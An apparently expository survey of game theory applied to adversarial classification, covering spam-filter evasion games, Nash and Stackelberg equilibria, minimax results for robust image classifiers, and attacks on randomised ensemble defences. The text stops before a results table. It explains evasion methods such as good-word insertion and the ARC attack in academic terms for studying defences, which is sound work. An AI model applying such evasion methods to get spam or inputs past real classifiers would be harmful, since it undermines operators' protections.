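# Game-theoretic models of adaptive attackers and defenders in adversarial classification

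## Players, payoffs and kinds of equilibrium

Adversarial classification is the branch of machine learning that studies classifiers whose inputs come partly from people trying to get past them. A classifier is a rule, usually learned from data, that assigns an input to a class, such as an email to "spam" or "legitimate", or a website visitor to "human" or "bot". Machine learning methods usually assume that a classifier's inputs in use will resemble the ones it learned from. A spammer who rewrites his messages after every rejection deliberately breaks that assumption. Since a 2004 paper on spam filters, researchers have mostly modelled the contest with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what somebody else chooses. They ask whether the contest has a stable outcome and who does well in it. The answers depend a good deal on who moves first and what the other side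 can see.

### Two errors and an attacker

A spam filter can make two kinds of error. It can let spam into the inbox, which is a missed attack (a false negative), or send a legitimate email to the spam folder, which is a false alarm (a false positive). The filter scores each email by how likely it is to be spam, and the operator picks a threshold above which everything counts as spam. *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from Google's machine-learning course, describes both errors and the threshold. Which error is more common depends largely on the threshold, since a low one leads to few missed attacks but many false alarms, and a high one does the reverse.

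Evasion means altering an input so that a deployed classifier puts it in the wrong class, and a very small change can be enough. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, took a standard type of spam filter and added a single word common in legitimate mail to spam emails. The share of spam that got through rose from 19% to 50%, and overall accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%. The 50% is an average over 100 random splits of the data with a standard deviation of 25 points, so it is imprecise, but the direction is clear enough. The false-alarm rate did not change because the attacker altered only spam.

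Theorists usually cap how far the attacker may go. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change he may make to an input; for an image it might be the most that any one pixel may shift. Adversarial risk is then the classifier's expected error when the attacker alters every input as harmfully as the budget allows. For a classifier f, an input x with true class y, and a change δ, that is

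R(f) = E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{ f(x + δ) ≠ y } ],

where E is the average over inputs and 1{…} equals 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. With ε at zero this is the ordinary error rate. The gap between the two can be wide. A simple network that Rios Insua and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits got 99% of them right, and 62% after a quick attack, though in the example they print both versions still look like a 2 to a human reader. The usual remedy is adversarial training, which means training a classifier on inputs already altered to fool its current version. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts it among the most promising defences and notes its price, which is lower accuracy.

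Real attackers are limited by the need to keep the attack working rather than by a budget ε. NIST recounts a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers went through 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in the research literature. In another case, according to US prosecutors, a man wore wigs to get fake driver's licences past a face-recognition service. Too much disguise can defeat the attacker's purpose, since a spam email that nobody clicks on earns nothing. The budget is a mathematical substitute for this limit, and a game can represent the limit more directly by making disguise reduce the attacker's payoff.

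### A small filter game

A simple example needs only two choices for each side. The defender sets her filter to strict or lenient. The attacker either attacks boldly, with messages that have a high payoff but are easy to spot, or hides, with toned-down messages that get past the filter on either setting but have a low payoff. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Attacker is bold | Attacker hides |
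|---|---|---|
| **Filter strict** | attacker gets −5, defender loses 3 | attacker gets 2, defender loses 5 |
| **Filter lenient** | attacker gets 10, defender loses 10 | attacker gets 2, defender loses 2 |

A strict filter adds 3 to the defender's loss through false alarms, whatever the attacker does. It stops bold attacks completely, so her total loss against them is 3. A hidden attack adds 2 to her loss under either filter setting, so her total loss is 5 if the filter is strict.

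A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the filter is lenient, the attacker's best response is to attack boldly, which earns him 10 instead of the 2 he would get by hiding. The defender's best response to bold attacks is to tighten the filter, which cuts her loss from 10 to 3. Against a strict filter the attacker hides, because hiding earns him 2 and a bold attack earns −5. Once he hides, the strict filter causes false alarms with no benefit to the defender, so she loosens it and the cycle starts again.

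A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. In each of the table's four cells, at least one player gains by changing, so the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, where each player makes a single definite choice. Economists know this cycle of changing choices from the inspection game, in which citizens decide whether to break the law and inspectors decide whether to inspect. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) describe the cycle in almost the same form in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*.

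John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies, meaning that they choose at random with fixed probabilities. The attacker and defender each mix only if the other's mixture leaves them indifferent among the options they mix, since they would otherwise always take the one they preferred. This condition can be used to find the equilibrium.

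Let p be the probability that the filter is strict and q the probability that the attacker is bold. The attacker's expected payoff is −5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 15p if he is bold and 2 if he hides. These are equal at p = 8/15, about 53%. The defender's expected loss is 3q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 2q with a strict filter and 10q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 8q with a lenient one. These are equal at q = 0.3. At this equilibrium, the defender's expected loss is 4.4 and the attacker's expected payoff is 2.

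The probabilities in a mixed equilibrium need not mean that a spammer chooses at random. Ishikawa and Fontanari interpret them as shares of a population, so q = 0.3 would mean that three in ten attackers are going bold at any time. John Harsanyi gave another interpretation in 1973, in which each player makes a definite choice based on payoffs that the opponent knows only approximately, so the choices look random from outside. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's model of very large populations, the shares of lawbreakers and inspectors circle around the mixed equilibrium and never settle on it, so a game can have an equilibrium that its players do not reach.

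The attacker's probability of 0.3 depends only on the defender's losses, and her probability of 8/15 depends only on his payoffs. Suppose his payoff when caught drops from −5 to −15. In the new equilibrium he goes bold exactly as often as before, while she is strict only 32% of the time and still loses 4.4. This is the "central paradox" in the title of Ishikawa and Fontanari's paper, in which heavier penalties don't change the rate of offending. (They argue that the paradox disappears in finite populations, where chance can eliminate a strategy altogether, and in their simulations high penalties do suppress crime.) Reducing the defender's loss from a false alarm, by contrast, does change the attacker's behaviour. If that loss were 1 instead of 3, he would go bold only one time in ten.

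Larger models have the same elements. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016), the attacker weighs the benefit of an attack against the loss from being detected, and the defender weighs detection against false alarms. The defender chooses among many possible classifiers, and the equilibria again involve randomising, this time over thresholds.

### Moving first

In the games described so far, neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. A Stackelberg equilibrium is the outcome when one player, the leader, commits first and the other, the follower, responds after seeing the commitment. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, stresses that the leader cannot backtrack and that the follower actually sees the commitment.

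If the defender moves first and commits to a pure strategy, her loss exceeds the 4.4 from simultaneous play, because the attacker can respond to her choice. She loses 10 if she commits to "lenient", since he goes bold, and 5 if she commits to "strict", since he hides. Committing to a pure strategy does not hurt the leader in every game. In Conitzer's example, the leader gets 1 without commitment, 2 by committing to a pure strategy, and as much as 2.5 by committing to a mixed one.

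The filter's owner can also commit to a mixture, for example by announcing that the filter will be strict with probability 8/15, drawn afresh each day. The attacker then earns 2 whether he hides or goes bold. If he hides, her loss is 5 × 8/15 + 2 × 7/15 = 3.6. If he goes bold, it is about 6.3. Her loss therefore depends on what an indifferent attacker does. The theory assumes he hides, because she can always make hiding strictly better for him by shifting her probability very slightly. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) makes this point and proves the result for all two-by-two games with this circular structure and similar payoffs. If the filter is strict with probability 54%, the attacker earns 1.9 by going bold and 2 by hiding, so he hides and her loss is 3.62.

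The defender is strict with probability 8/15, the same as in the game without commitment. The whole improvement from 4.4 to 3.6 comes from the attacker giving up bold attacks, which he made 30% of the time without commitment, and he is no worse off.

Commitment has two catches. The first is that the defender has to keep to it. Once the attacker is hiding, she would rather be lenient every day and lose only 2, and an attacker who suspects this will go bold again. *Recursive Inspection Games* gives the inspector a "roulette wheel", a randomising device whose odds the other side can verify. The second catch is that being strict 8/15 of the time is only just enough to deter bold attacks. At 50% strict, going bold earns the attacker 2.5, so he does it, and her loss jumps to 6.5. Being too strict does much less harm, since every ten extra percentage points add only 0.3 to her loss. A defender unsure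 of the attacker's payoffs should therefore lean strict. At 80% strict she loses 4.4 whatever he does, which is no worse than the equilibrium without commitment, and she needs to know nothing about him.

What the attacker observes matters as much as the order of play. Conitzer notes that committing to a mixture differs from drawing a pure strategy at random and committing to that, because in the second case the follower sees the result of the draw. If the filter's setting leaks each morning, the attacker hides on strict days and goes bold on lenient ones, and the defender's average loss rises to about 7.3. She would lose only 5 by leaving the filter on strict. Randomising helps her only if the attacker knows the probabilities but not the day's setting.

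NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about a system, from black-box attackers, who may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. With recent techniques, even black-box attackers can typically evade a classifier using fewer than 1,000 queries.

Commitment loses its value in a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The filter game is nonzero-sum: when a strict filter stops a bold attack, both sides are out of pocket. Now replace the attacker with a spiteful one, whose payoff in every cell is whatever the defender loses. Her best mixture becomes 80% strict, and she loses 4.4 whether she announces it or keeps quiet. That is John von Neumann's minimax theorem at work. Minimax means choosing so that the worst the opponent can do is as mild as possible, and the theorem guarantees, for finite zero-sum games in mixed strategies, that

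min over p of max over q of L(p, q) = max over q of min over p of L(p, q),

where L is the defender's expected loss. The left side is what she loses when he replies to her mixture, the right side what she loses when she replies to his, and they are the same number. In nonzero-sum games, Conitzer adds, the best mixed commitment can help and does not hurt, provided ties break the leader's way. So the 0.8 that the filter's owner gains by announcing her odds exists only because her opponent wants money and does not care what she loses. Adversarial risk, as defined above, has the spiteful attacker built in, and whether that game has an equilibrium is a harder matter, since the players there have infinitely many choices.

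Some security forces commit to random schedules. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) names two systems that use them, ARMOR at Los Angeles airport and IRIS for the US Federal Air Marshals. Both assume that the adversary observes the defender's strategy and then picks his best response, but according to the paper, a defender often cannot tell whether he has observed it. The paper's main result is that in a broad class of such games, any strategy that is best to commit to is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. The defender can therefore play it without knowing whether the adversary has watched, as with the 8/15 here.

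Rios Insua and colleagues raise a deeper objection, doubting that the players know each other's payoffs. Most models of adversarial classification assume that payoffs are common knowledge, although attackers try to conceal what they want and what they can do. To compute 8/15, the defender had to know the attacker's payoffs of 10, −5 and 2.

Several kinds of evidence, of uneven quality, bear on whether real contests behave like this one. Theorems show what follows from the assumptions, but not whether anybody satisfies them. Computation can find approximate equilibria in games far too large to solve by hand. In controlled experiments, attackers and defenders compete for a few rounds under known conditions, usually with much less at stake than in the field. Deployed systems, such as the CAPTCHA puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, face attackers with real money to gain, but nobody controls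 the other conditions. Military reports cover the contests with the highest stakes and are the hardest to check, because both sides have reasons to hide their failures.

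## The spam-filter game of 2004, the first formal model

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modeled the contest between a spam filter and a spammer as a game, with payoffs for both sides and a way to compute each side's best response. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, calls this the field's first work. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, describes the contest before it was modeled. Filters learned to block subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!" and words such as "viagra". Spammers then wrote "v.ia.g.ra" or hid HTML comments inside words, and some filters began to strip out these additions and count them as evidence of spam. People updated the filters by hand each time, and Dalvi and colleagues wanted to automate part of that work.

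### What each side wants

In the simplest version of the model, an email is a list of yes/no features, each recording whether a particular vocabulary word appears. The defender gains 1 point for a correct verdict, loses 1 for delivering a spam, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the experiment, for blocking a legitimate email. She may also lose points for each feature she measures, but the spam experiments don't test this part of the model because reading words takes almost no effort.

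The spammer earns 20 for each spam delivered and nothing for one that the filter blocks. Changing feature i costs him an amount Wᵢ, and the cost W(x, x′) of turning email x into email x′ is the sum over the features he changes. He cannot touch legitimate mail. Each player maximises an average over all emails:

defender: E [ U_C(verdict, true class) − measuring costs ]

spammer: E [ U_A(verdict, true class) − W(x, x′) ]

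These costs take the place of the perturbation budget ε, since beyond some point a disguise costs more than the delivery earns.

The filter is naive Bayes, which was then the standard method for spam. It is "naive" because it treats the words of an email as independent of one another once the class is known, so each word adds its own amount to a score, the log-odds:

score(x) = ln [ P(spam) / P(legitimate) ] + Σ ln [ P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate) ].

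Words common in spam raise an email's score, and words common in legitimate mail lower it. The filter blocks an email when its score exceeds a threshold set by the defender's payoffs. With a false-alarm penalty of 10, the threshold is ln(11/2), about 1.7, so the filter blocks an email only if it is at least 5.5 times as likely to be spam as legitimate. With a penalty of 1,000, the odds must reach about 500 to 1.

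### The cheapest disguise

Suppose a spam email scores 3 points above the filter's threshold, and the spammer knows a number of "good" words that each lower the score by 1.2 points and cost 1 to add. Two words lower the score by only 2.4, but three lower it by 3.6, so the filter delivers the email. The three words cost 3 and delivery is worth 20, so the spammer gains by adding them. With these values, he would give up only on emails about 23 points or more above the threshold.

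With the penalty at 10, the email started at odds of about 110 to 1 in favour of spam and ended at about 3 to 1. The filter's score still favours spam, but the odds are too low for a defender who strongly wants to avoid false alarms.

When every word costs the same, the spammer simply adds the strongest words first. When costs differ, he faces a version of the knapsack problem, the problem of packing a bag of limited size with items of different weights and values. Each word change has a cost and removes a number of points, and he wants the set with the lowest total cost that removes at least 3 points. He can miss that set if he starts with the word that removes the most points per unit of cost. Suppose one word removes 2.4 points at a cost of 1 and another removes 3.2 points at a cost of 2. If he starts with the first word, he is still 0.6 points short and adds the second, for a total cost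 of 3. The second word alone would have been enough, at a cost of 2.

The knapsack problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Dalvi and colleagues make it manageable by rounding the points to whole units. Their algorithm then finds the lowest-cost way to remove one unit, two units and so on, first with one feature, then with two, reusing the earlier answers. Finer rounding gives a more exact answer but takes longer.

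### Working back to the original

The defender now has to judge an email that may be a disguised version of something else. Legitimate mail has not changed, so the only probability she must correct is how often spam looks like x′:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x that the spammer would send as x′.

The defender cannot check every possible x, but she knows that the spammer adds only words he needs. For each word in the email, she therefore checks whether the email would be over the threshold without it. If so, the word is suspect. The disguised email above is 0.6 points under the threshold, and removing any one of the three added words would put it 0.6 points over, so all three are suspect. A legitimate email 2 points under the threshold, with no word worth more than 1.2 points, contains no suspect words.

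The defender then adds up the probabilities of the spam emails that could have been altered to produce x′. Suppose each of the three words the spammer may have added appears in one spam in a hundred. Under naive Bayes, the same spam without one of those words is 99 times as common as the spam with it. If she counts only the three originals that differ from x′ by one word, spam looks like x′ about 300 times as often as the old filter assumed. The odds that the email is spam rise from 3 to 1 to roughly 900 to 1, so she blocks it. In their experiments, Dalvi and colleagues found that counting only these near neighbours was enough for good predictions.

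The sum also includes x′ itself, but only if the spammer would have sent it unchanged, either because it already passes the filter or because a disguise would cost too much. If an email is over the threshold and a spammer could have disguised it at little cost, the formula gives it zero probability of being spam, because the model assumes the spammer would have disguised it. The new filter therefore delivers it. This rescues legitimate emails that happen to look like spam, which "Adversarial Classification" reports as a benefit. The filter would also deliver spam from a real spammer who had not bothered to disguise it.

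This certainty comes from the model's assumptions. Both players have complete information. Each knows the other's payoffs and costs, and the spammer knows every probability in the filter. He believes that the defender is unaware of him, so he tries to beat her original filter. She assumes that he disguises his mail optimally and that nobody has tampered with her training data. The model also assumes that changing one word into another directly never costs more than going through a third word. Dalvi and colleagues concede that complete information is unlikely in practice, but think that each side could make a rough guess. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) drop the assumption in *Adversarial classification*. Their defender has only a probability for each possible disguise, so she need not treat undisguised spam as impossible.

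The order of moves also favours the defender. The spammer responds to the existing filter, the defender then improves it knowing his exact plan, and the main game ends there. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, point out that the spammer never gets to respond to the improved filter.

### The test on Ling-Spam

Dalvi and colleagues tried the model on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails. They simulated a spammer with three kinds of disguise. He could add words at a cost of 1 each, add words at a cost of 0.1 per character, or replace words with synonyms from a dictionary database at a cost of 1 each. These are the spam emails that got through, out of 481, when the penalty for a false alarm was 10:

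| Spammer's disguise | Ordinary naive Bayes | Adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported |
| Adds words, priced per word | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, priced per character | 477 | 94 |
| Swaps in synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When spammers added words, all their spam got past the ordinary filter, but the adversary-aware filter restored detection to its level without an attacker. When spammers substituted synonyms, the aware filter recovered most of the loss but still missed 70 more spam emails than the ordinary filter had missed without an attacker. The ordinary filter blocked two legitimate messages, while the aware filter blocked none in the word-adding tests and one in the synonym test. Raising the penalty for blocking legitimate mail to 1,000 made both filters more permissive. The aware filter then missed 164 spam emails in the test that measured the spammer's effort by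 the number of words added.

On a second collection, where more than half of the emails were spam, the attack made the ordinary filter's average payoff negative, meaning the defender lost more from delivered spam than she gained from correct classifications.

The results show that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold. The simulated spammer's behavior matched the aware filter's predictions exactly, because both came from the same equations. The missing figure in the first row would have shown what happens when the spammer behaves differently.

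### Equilibria they could not compute

A game theorist would normally look for a Nash equilibrium here, and Dalvi and colleagues state that one always exists in a special case. In their binary cost model, the spammer can either turn one message into another at a cost of one unit or cannot do it at all. A computer can find the equilibrium of this game in time polynomial in the number of possible messages. The paper omits the proof for lack of space. The result also requires exact probabilities for every possible message, which neither player will have in practice.

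Dalvi and colleagues thought the general case intractable because there are too many strategies. With n yes/no words there are 2ⁿ possible messages, and a filter is any way of dividing them into spam and legitimate, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ filters. Five words give 32 messages and over four billion filters. With ten words, the number of filters has more than 300 digits. In the worst case, the running time of the best general algorithms then known was exponential in the number of strategies, which is already doubly exponential in the number of words. Nash's theorem guarantees a mixed-strategy equilibrium when the vocabulary is finite, but it gives no efficient way to find one.

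Their other objection would apply even with unlimited computing power. An equilibrium strategy is based on the assumption that the opponent plays optimally, which they considered "highly unrealistic" for spammers. They wrote that standard game theory gives no guidance when the opponent plays badly.

### The repeated game

The researchers had the spammer and the defender take turns. At the end of each round, the spammer trains a naive Bayes copy of the current filter on its verdicts and disguises the original spam again to evade that copy. The defender then works out her best response to the new disguise, and the next round begins. The copy performed nearly as well as the real filter, so the researchers considered it reasonable to let the spammer target the copy.

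"Adversarial Classification" (Dalvi et al., 2004) tested the game on the Ling-Spam email dataset, with the spammer adding words to messages. The filter designed to account for the spammer's changes did better than ordinary naive Bayes in every round, and its lead was largest when the penalty for blocking a legitimate email was 1,000. Play never reached an equilibrium, and the defender's average payoff kept alternating between two values.

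The spammer's best good words, those that most strongly indicate legitimate mail, alternate between rounds. Suppose they are "syntax" and "phonology" at the start, since both are common on a linguistics list and almost never appear in spam. The spammer adds them to every email he sends. The aware filter catches these emails, and the next naive Bayes model, trained on the filter's verdicts, learns that "syntax" is common in spam. The spammer then switches to the next-best words, perhaps "conference" and "abstract". Because the new spam doesn't contain "syntax", the following model again treats that word as a sign of legitimate mail, while "conference" has become suspicious. The spammer goes back to "syntax", so each set of words is good in every other round.

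The set-up probably contributes to the cycle. The defender trains each new model only on the latest round, so the model retains nothing about the trick used in the round before. If the defender had pooled mail from several rounds, "syntax" would still have counted somewhat as evidence of spam, and the swings might have been smaller or slower. Dalvi and colleagues left open when repeated play converges, and later work found both cycling and convergence.

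### What a simulated spammer can show

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) defend simulating attacks by comparing it to how experts test networks and ciphers. A successful simulated attack reveals a real weakness, but a failed one proves much less, because spammers are unpredictable and, according to Lowd and Meek, nobody knows how well a filter works until it is deployed. They doubt that the 2004 filter would hold up against imperfect but persistent spammers.

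The spammer's success depends heavily on how much he knows. The fully informed spammer in the 2004 game got all 481 emails through. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) reports adding random words to a small spam, without any feedback on what got through, and his own filter delivered only 0.04% of the altered emails. The filters and the mail differed, so the comparison is rough. Lowd and Meek's results fall in between. On email labelled by Hotmail users, adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam. But 112 words chosen by comparing news articles with a public spam archive were enough to get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes, and a spammer who could probe the filter with test messages needed fewer. Assuming complete information therefore makes the attack look easier than it is, but spammers can evade filters without it.

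Lowd and Meek also found the first half of the 2004 cycle in more realistic data. Their probing attacks made naive Bayes block 63% or 87% less spam, depending on the attack. After retraining on disguised spam, the filter blocked as much as before or slightly more. Lowd and Meek wrote that good words "soon cease to be good" when spammers overuse them. They did not test the second half of the cycle, in which the spammer looks for new words.

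The moves in the 2004 game were realistic for their time. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) had written that there are only two ways to get past this kind of filter, adding good words or using fewer bad ones, and that spammers were trying both, so far without success. Both still matter. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) describes tests in which adding or substituting words cut accuracy sharply, while obfuscating words had little effect.

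The simulated spammer cannot invent new tactics, because he has a fixed vocabulary and only one kind of move. Once he has used up his second-best words, he can only go back to the first ones. The spammers Fawcett describes went on to use punctuation, fake HTML tags and nonsense words that the reader never sees, none of which were features in the filters they were trying to beat. Dalvi and colleagues expected this. They wrote that such filters would always need regular human intervention, and suggested letting people add new features in each round of the game.

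## Whether the worst-case game has an equilibrium

The spammer in the 2004 game had a fixed list of words, so by Nash's theorem the game had an equilibrium, even if nobody could compute it. Most later work on robust classifiers concerns images and other continuous inputs. The attacker can shift a pixel by any amount up to his budget and the defender can draw the line between classes anywhere, so both have infinitely many choices. Nash's theorem does not cover such games, and some of them have no equilibrium. For example, a game in which two players each name a number and the larger number wins has no equilibrium, because the loser can always switch to a larger number.

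### The minimax problem

Robust learning sets the defender this problem:

min over f of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ( f(x + δ), y ) ].

This is the adversarial risk with the count of errors replaced by a general loss ℓ, which measures how wrong an answer is. The defender wants the classifier f that minimizes this risk. The standard reference for this formulation is *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry et al., 2018). Adversarial training solves the problem approximately.

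The worst-case problem is a zero-sum game in which the attacker moves second, choosing δ after seeing f. Swapping "min" and "max" gives a game in which he must choose how to alter the inputs before he sees the classifier. Knowing the classifier never hurts him, so he does at least as well in the original game. Theorists call the difference between the two games' values the duality gap. An equilibrium exists when the gap is zero and each side has a choice that achieves the common value. If the gap is zero but a side can only approach that value, the game has approximate equilibria, in which neither player can gain more than an arbitrarily small amount by changing strategy.

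Three papers reached answers that seem to conflict. *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proved that the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) proved that it always has approximate equilibria if both players may randomise. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) proved that it has an equilibrium in pure strategies. All three can be right because they study slightly different games, which vary in the set of classifiers the defender may use, whether the players may randomise, and whether the attacker incurs a penalty for changing inputs.

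### Three points on a line

Meunier and colleagues use a simple example to argue for randomising. Half of the inputs belong to class −1 and are at 0 on a line. The other half belong to class +1 and are split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker may move any input by up to 1. The defender has two classifiers. The "left" classifier assigns +1 to inputs left of −1/2 and −1 to the rest, while the "right" classifier assigns +1 to inputs right of 1/2 and −1 to the rest. With no attacker, each classifier gets a quarter of the inputs wrong because it misclassifies the +1 inputs on the opposite side.

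With an attacker, each classifier mislabels every input, so its adversarial risk is 1. Against the left classifier, the attacker moves the inputs at 0 to −1, where the classifier labels them +1, and the inputs at −1 to 0, where it labels them −1. It already mislabels the inputs at 1 without an attack. By symmetry, the same is true of the right classifier.

Now let the defender toss a fair coin for each input to decide which classifier to use. The attacker knows the odds but not the result. He still beats her on all the +1 inputs by moving them to 0, where both classifiers give −1. An input that starts at 0 is harder for him. If he sends it left he fools only the left classifier, and if he sends it right he fools only the right one, so he succeeds half the time. The adversarial risk is

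1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

If the attacker always sent those inputs to the right, the defender could cut the risk to 1/2 by always using the left classifier instead of tossing a coin. So the attacker also has to toss a coin. When both do, neither gains by changing strategy, so the game has a mixed equilibrium with a risk of 3/4.

Flipping a coin lowers the adversarial risk by 1/4 here, but only because the defender's choice of classifiers is so limited. If she could also assign +1 to every input, she would misclassify every input that starts at 0 and classify all others correctly, wherever the attacker moved them. Her adversarial risk would then be 1/2 without a coin flip.

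No classifier has a worst-case error below one half. The attacker can move all the +1 inputs to 0 and leave the −1 inputs where they are, so that all inputs are at 0, half from each class. The defender is then wrong half the time, whichever label she gives that point. If she always predicts +1 and he moves the inputs this way, neither gains by changing strategy, so this is a pure-strategy equilibrium.

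Pydi and Jog prove a general version in which the defender may label any set of inputs +1. For two classes in Euclidean space with 0-1 loss, the duality gap is zero and both players have optimal strategies. The attacker shifts whole distributions, so he may send inputs that start at the same point to different places, as long as none moves farther than ε. In more general spaces, their theorems guarantee only approximate equilibria. The Euclidean result depends on the defender's freedom to choose any set, so it does not carry over to a neural network of fixed size, which cannot represent every set.

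### An attacker who pays for his changes

In the pure equilibrium on the line, the defender labels every input +1, so the attacker gains nothing by moving the +1 inputs to 0. He moves them there only to keep her from using a better classifier.

Suppose each move now slightly reduces the attacker's payoff. He leaves the +1 inputs where they are, and the defender can classify every input correctly by labeling the area around 0 as −1 and everything else as +1. The attacker then gains by moving the inputs at 0 to 1 and the others to 0, which makes every label wrong. The defender responds by swapping her labels. The attacker's best choice is now to leave every input in place, because all unmoved inputs are misclassified. The defender swaps the labels back, and the cycle starts again.

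Pinot and colleagues prove a similar result well beyond this example. Their attacker maximises the adversarial risk minus a penalty λΩ, where λ is between 0 and 1 and Ω is either the share of inputs he changes or the average distance he moves them. The first penalty represents, among other things, a limit on how many queries he can send. If the two classes are spread over the whole input space and neither side randomises, no equilibrium exists under either penalty, however small λ is.

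The proof uses the strip of inputs within ε of the boundary between the classes. An attacker who is penalized for changing inputs changes only those in the strip, because he cannot move the others across the boundary. If the penalty is per input changed, he moves every +1 input out of the +1 side of the strip. The inputs left there belong to class −1, so the defender relabels that side as −1, and the attack is then no longer the attacker's best one.

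An attacker who faces no penalty can prevent this. Pinot and colleagues describe two bell-shaped classes side by side, with an attacker who pushes every input as far as he can towards the boundary, including those too far away to cross it. The pushed inputs refill the strip, the boundary stays where it was, and the game has an equilibrium. Pinot and colleagues call it "pathological". For a self-driving car, such an attacker would have to alter every image the camera might receive, whether or not the change helped him. Pydi and Jog attribute the difference between the two results to the penalty.

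The better assumption depends on what one wants to describe. Real attackers usually lose something by making changes, and the simulated spammer of 2004 added only the words it needed, so Pinot's version describes spammers better. Laboratory tests of image classifiers mostly use the other version, in which changes within ε carry no penalty.

The difference also affects how well attacks transfer from one classifier to another. Pinot and colleagues conclude from their theorem that an attack designed to work on every classifier is never the best attack on any particular one. They also conclude that adversarial training never ends in a perfect defence, because once the classifier resists one attack, a different attack becomes the best.

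Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, reach nearly the opposite view of transfer for an attacker who faces no penalty for changing inputs. They extend Pydi and Jog's results from error counts to surrogate losses, the smoother substitutes that training minimises because minimising the error count directly is computationally intractable. In their setting, certain attacks are the strongest possible against every function that minimises the loss under attack. They suggest that adversarial examples are a property of the data more than of any one model, which might explain why an attack built for one network often works on another. Their theorem concerns perfect minimisers, though, which trained networks only approximate. They also cite a 2022 finding that some commonly used surrogates are not consistent, so a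 classifier can come arbitrarily close to the lowest loss under attack without coming close to the lowest error.

### When both sides randomise

Meunier and colleagues drop the requirement that the defender be free to choose any region. She may have any set of classifiers, even just two, provided that she can mix them. The attacker may move identical inputs to different random points within ε without penalty. For any bounded loss that meets a mild continuity condition, they prove that the duality gap is zero. An optimal attack always exists, but an optimal mixture of classifiers may not. In that case, the defender can only get arbitrarily close to the game's value, and the equilibrium is approximate. The equilibrium is exact if she has finitely many classifiers.

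Randomising doesn't help the attacker against a classifier he can see, because for each input some single change works at least as well. It matters when he must commit first. In the three-point example, if he had always moved inputs to the right, the defender's response would have cut the risk from 3/4 to 1/2. If the defender randomises optimally, an attacker who doesn't know her probabilities can do as much harm as one who does. Pinot and colleagues had left open whether the game has an equilibrium when both sides randomise, and this theorem settles the question for an attacker who incurs no penalty for changes within the budget.

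The theorem does not show how much a real defender gains by mixing. Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and beat ordinary adversarial training by a little more than one percentage point. Two networks took about four times as long to train as one, and four took about twelve times as long. They warn that precise conclusions are difficult to draw.

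### A randomised defence and the attack that broke it

Pinot and colleagues had reported a much larger gain. They proved that their game has no pure equilibrium and that a mixture can beat any single classifier in it. The mixture combines a classifier with a second one that is the best response to the strongest attack on the first. Changes that fool the first classifier tend to fail on the second.

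Their practical method first trains a network by adversarial training, then trains the companion in the ordinary way on adversarial images made against the first network. For each input, the defender uses the first network with probability 0.8 and the companion with probability 0.2. Pinot and colleagues tested the mixture with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes an image in many small steps, each in the direction that increases the loss most. They adapted PGD to the mixture by having it increase the average loss of the two networks. The attack could change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8/255, about 3% of the full brightness range.

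On CIFAR-10, the mixture classified 55% of attacked images correctly, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone and 0% for an undefended network. On clean images, it was slightly less accurate than adversarial training, at 80% compared with 83%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the gain under attack was 14 points.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, asked whether such gains were real and found a flaw in the attack. Suppose the attacker can move an input by up to 1 in any direction, and that moving it 0.8 east fools network A while moving it 0.8 north fools network B. If the defender picks a network by tossing a fair coin, either move succeeds half the time. But an attack on the average loss heads north-east, and a diagonal step of length 1 moves the input only about 0.71 in each direction. That fools neither network,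 so the mixture looks safe. For linear classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that each step of the averaged attack behaves like an attack on some other classifier, which may not be in the mixture.

Their own attack, ARC, attacks the networks one at a time, starting with the one the defender uses most often. It adds the step that would fool that network and keeps the result only if the mixture's expected accuracy does not go up. For mixtures of linear two-class classifiers that all classify the input correctly, they prove that ARC finds a harmful change whenever one exists. For neural networks, ARC treats each network as roughly linear near the current image, takes a small step, and repeats.

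They rebuilt Pinot's pairs of networks and tested them with both attacks. The figures are percentages of attacked images classified correctly. The budget is 8/255 per pixel value, or 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

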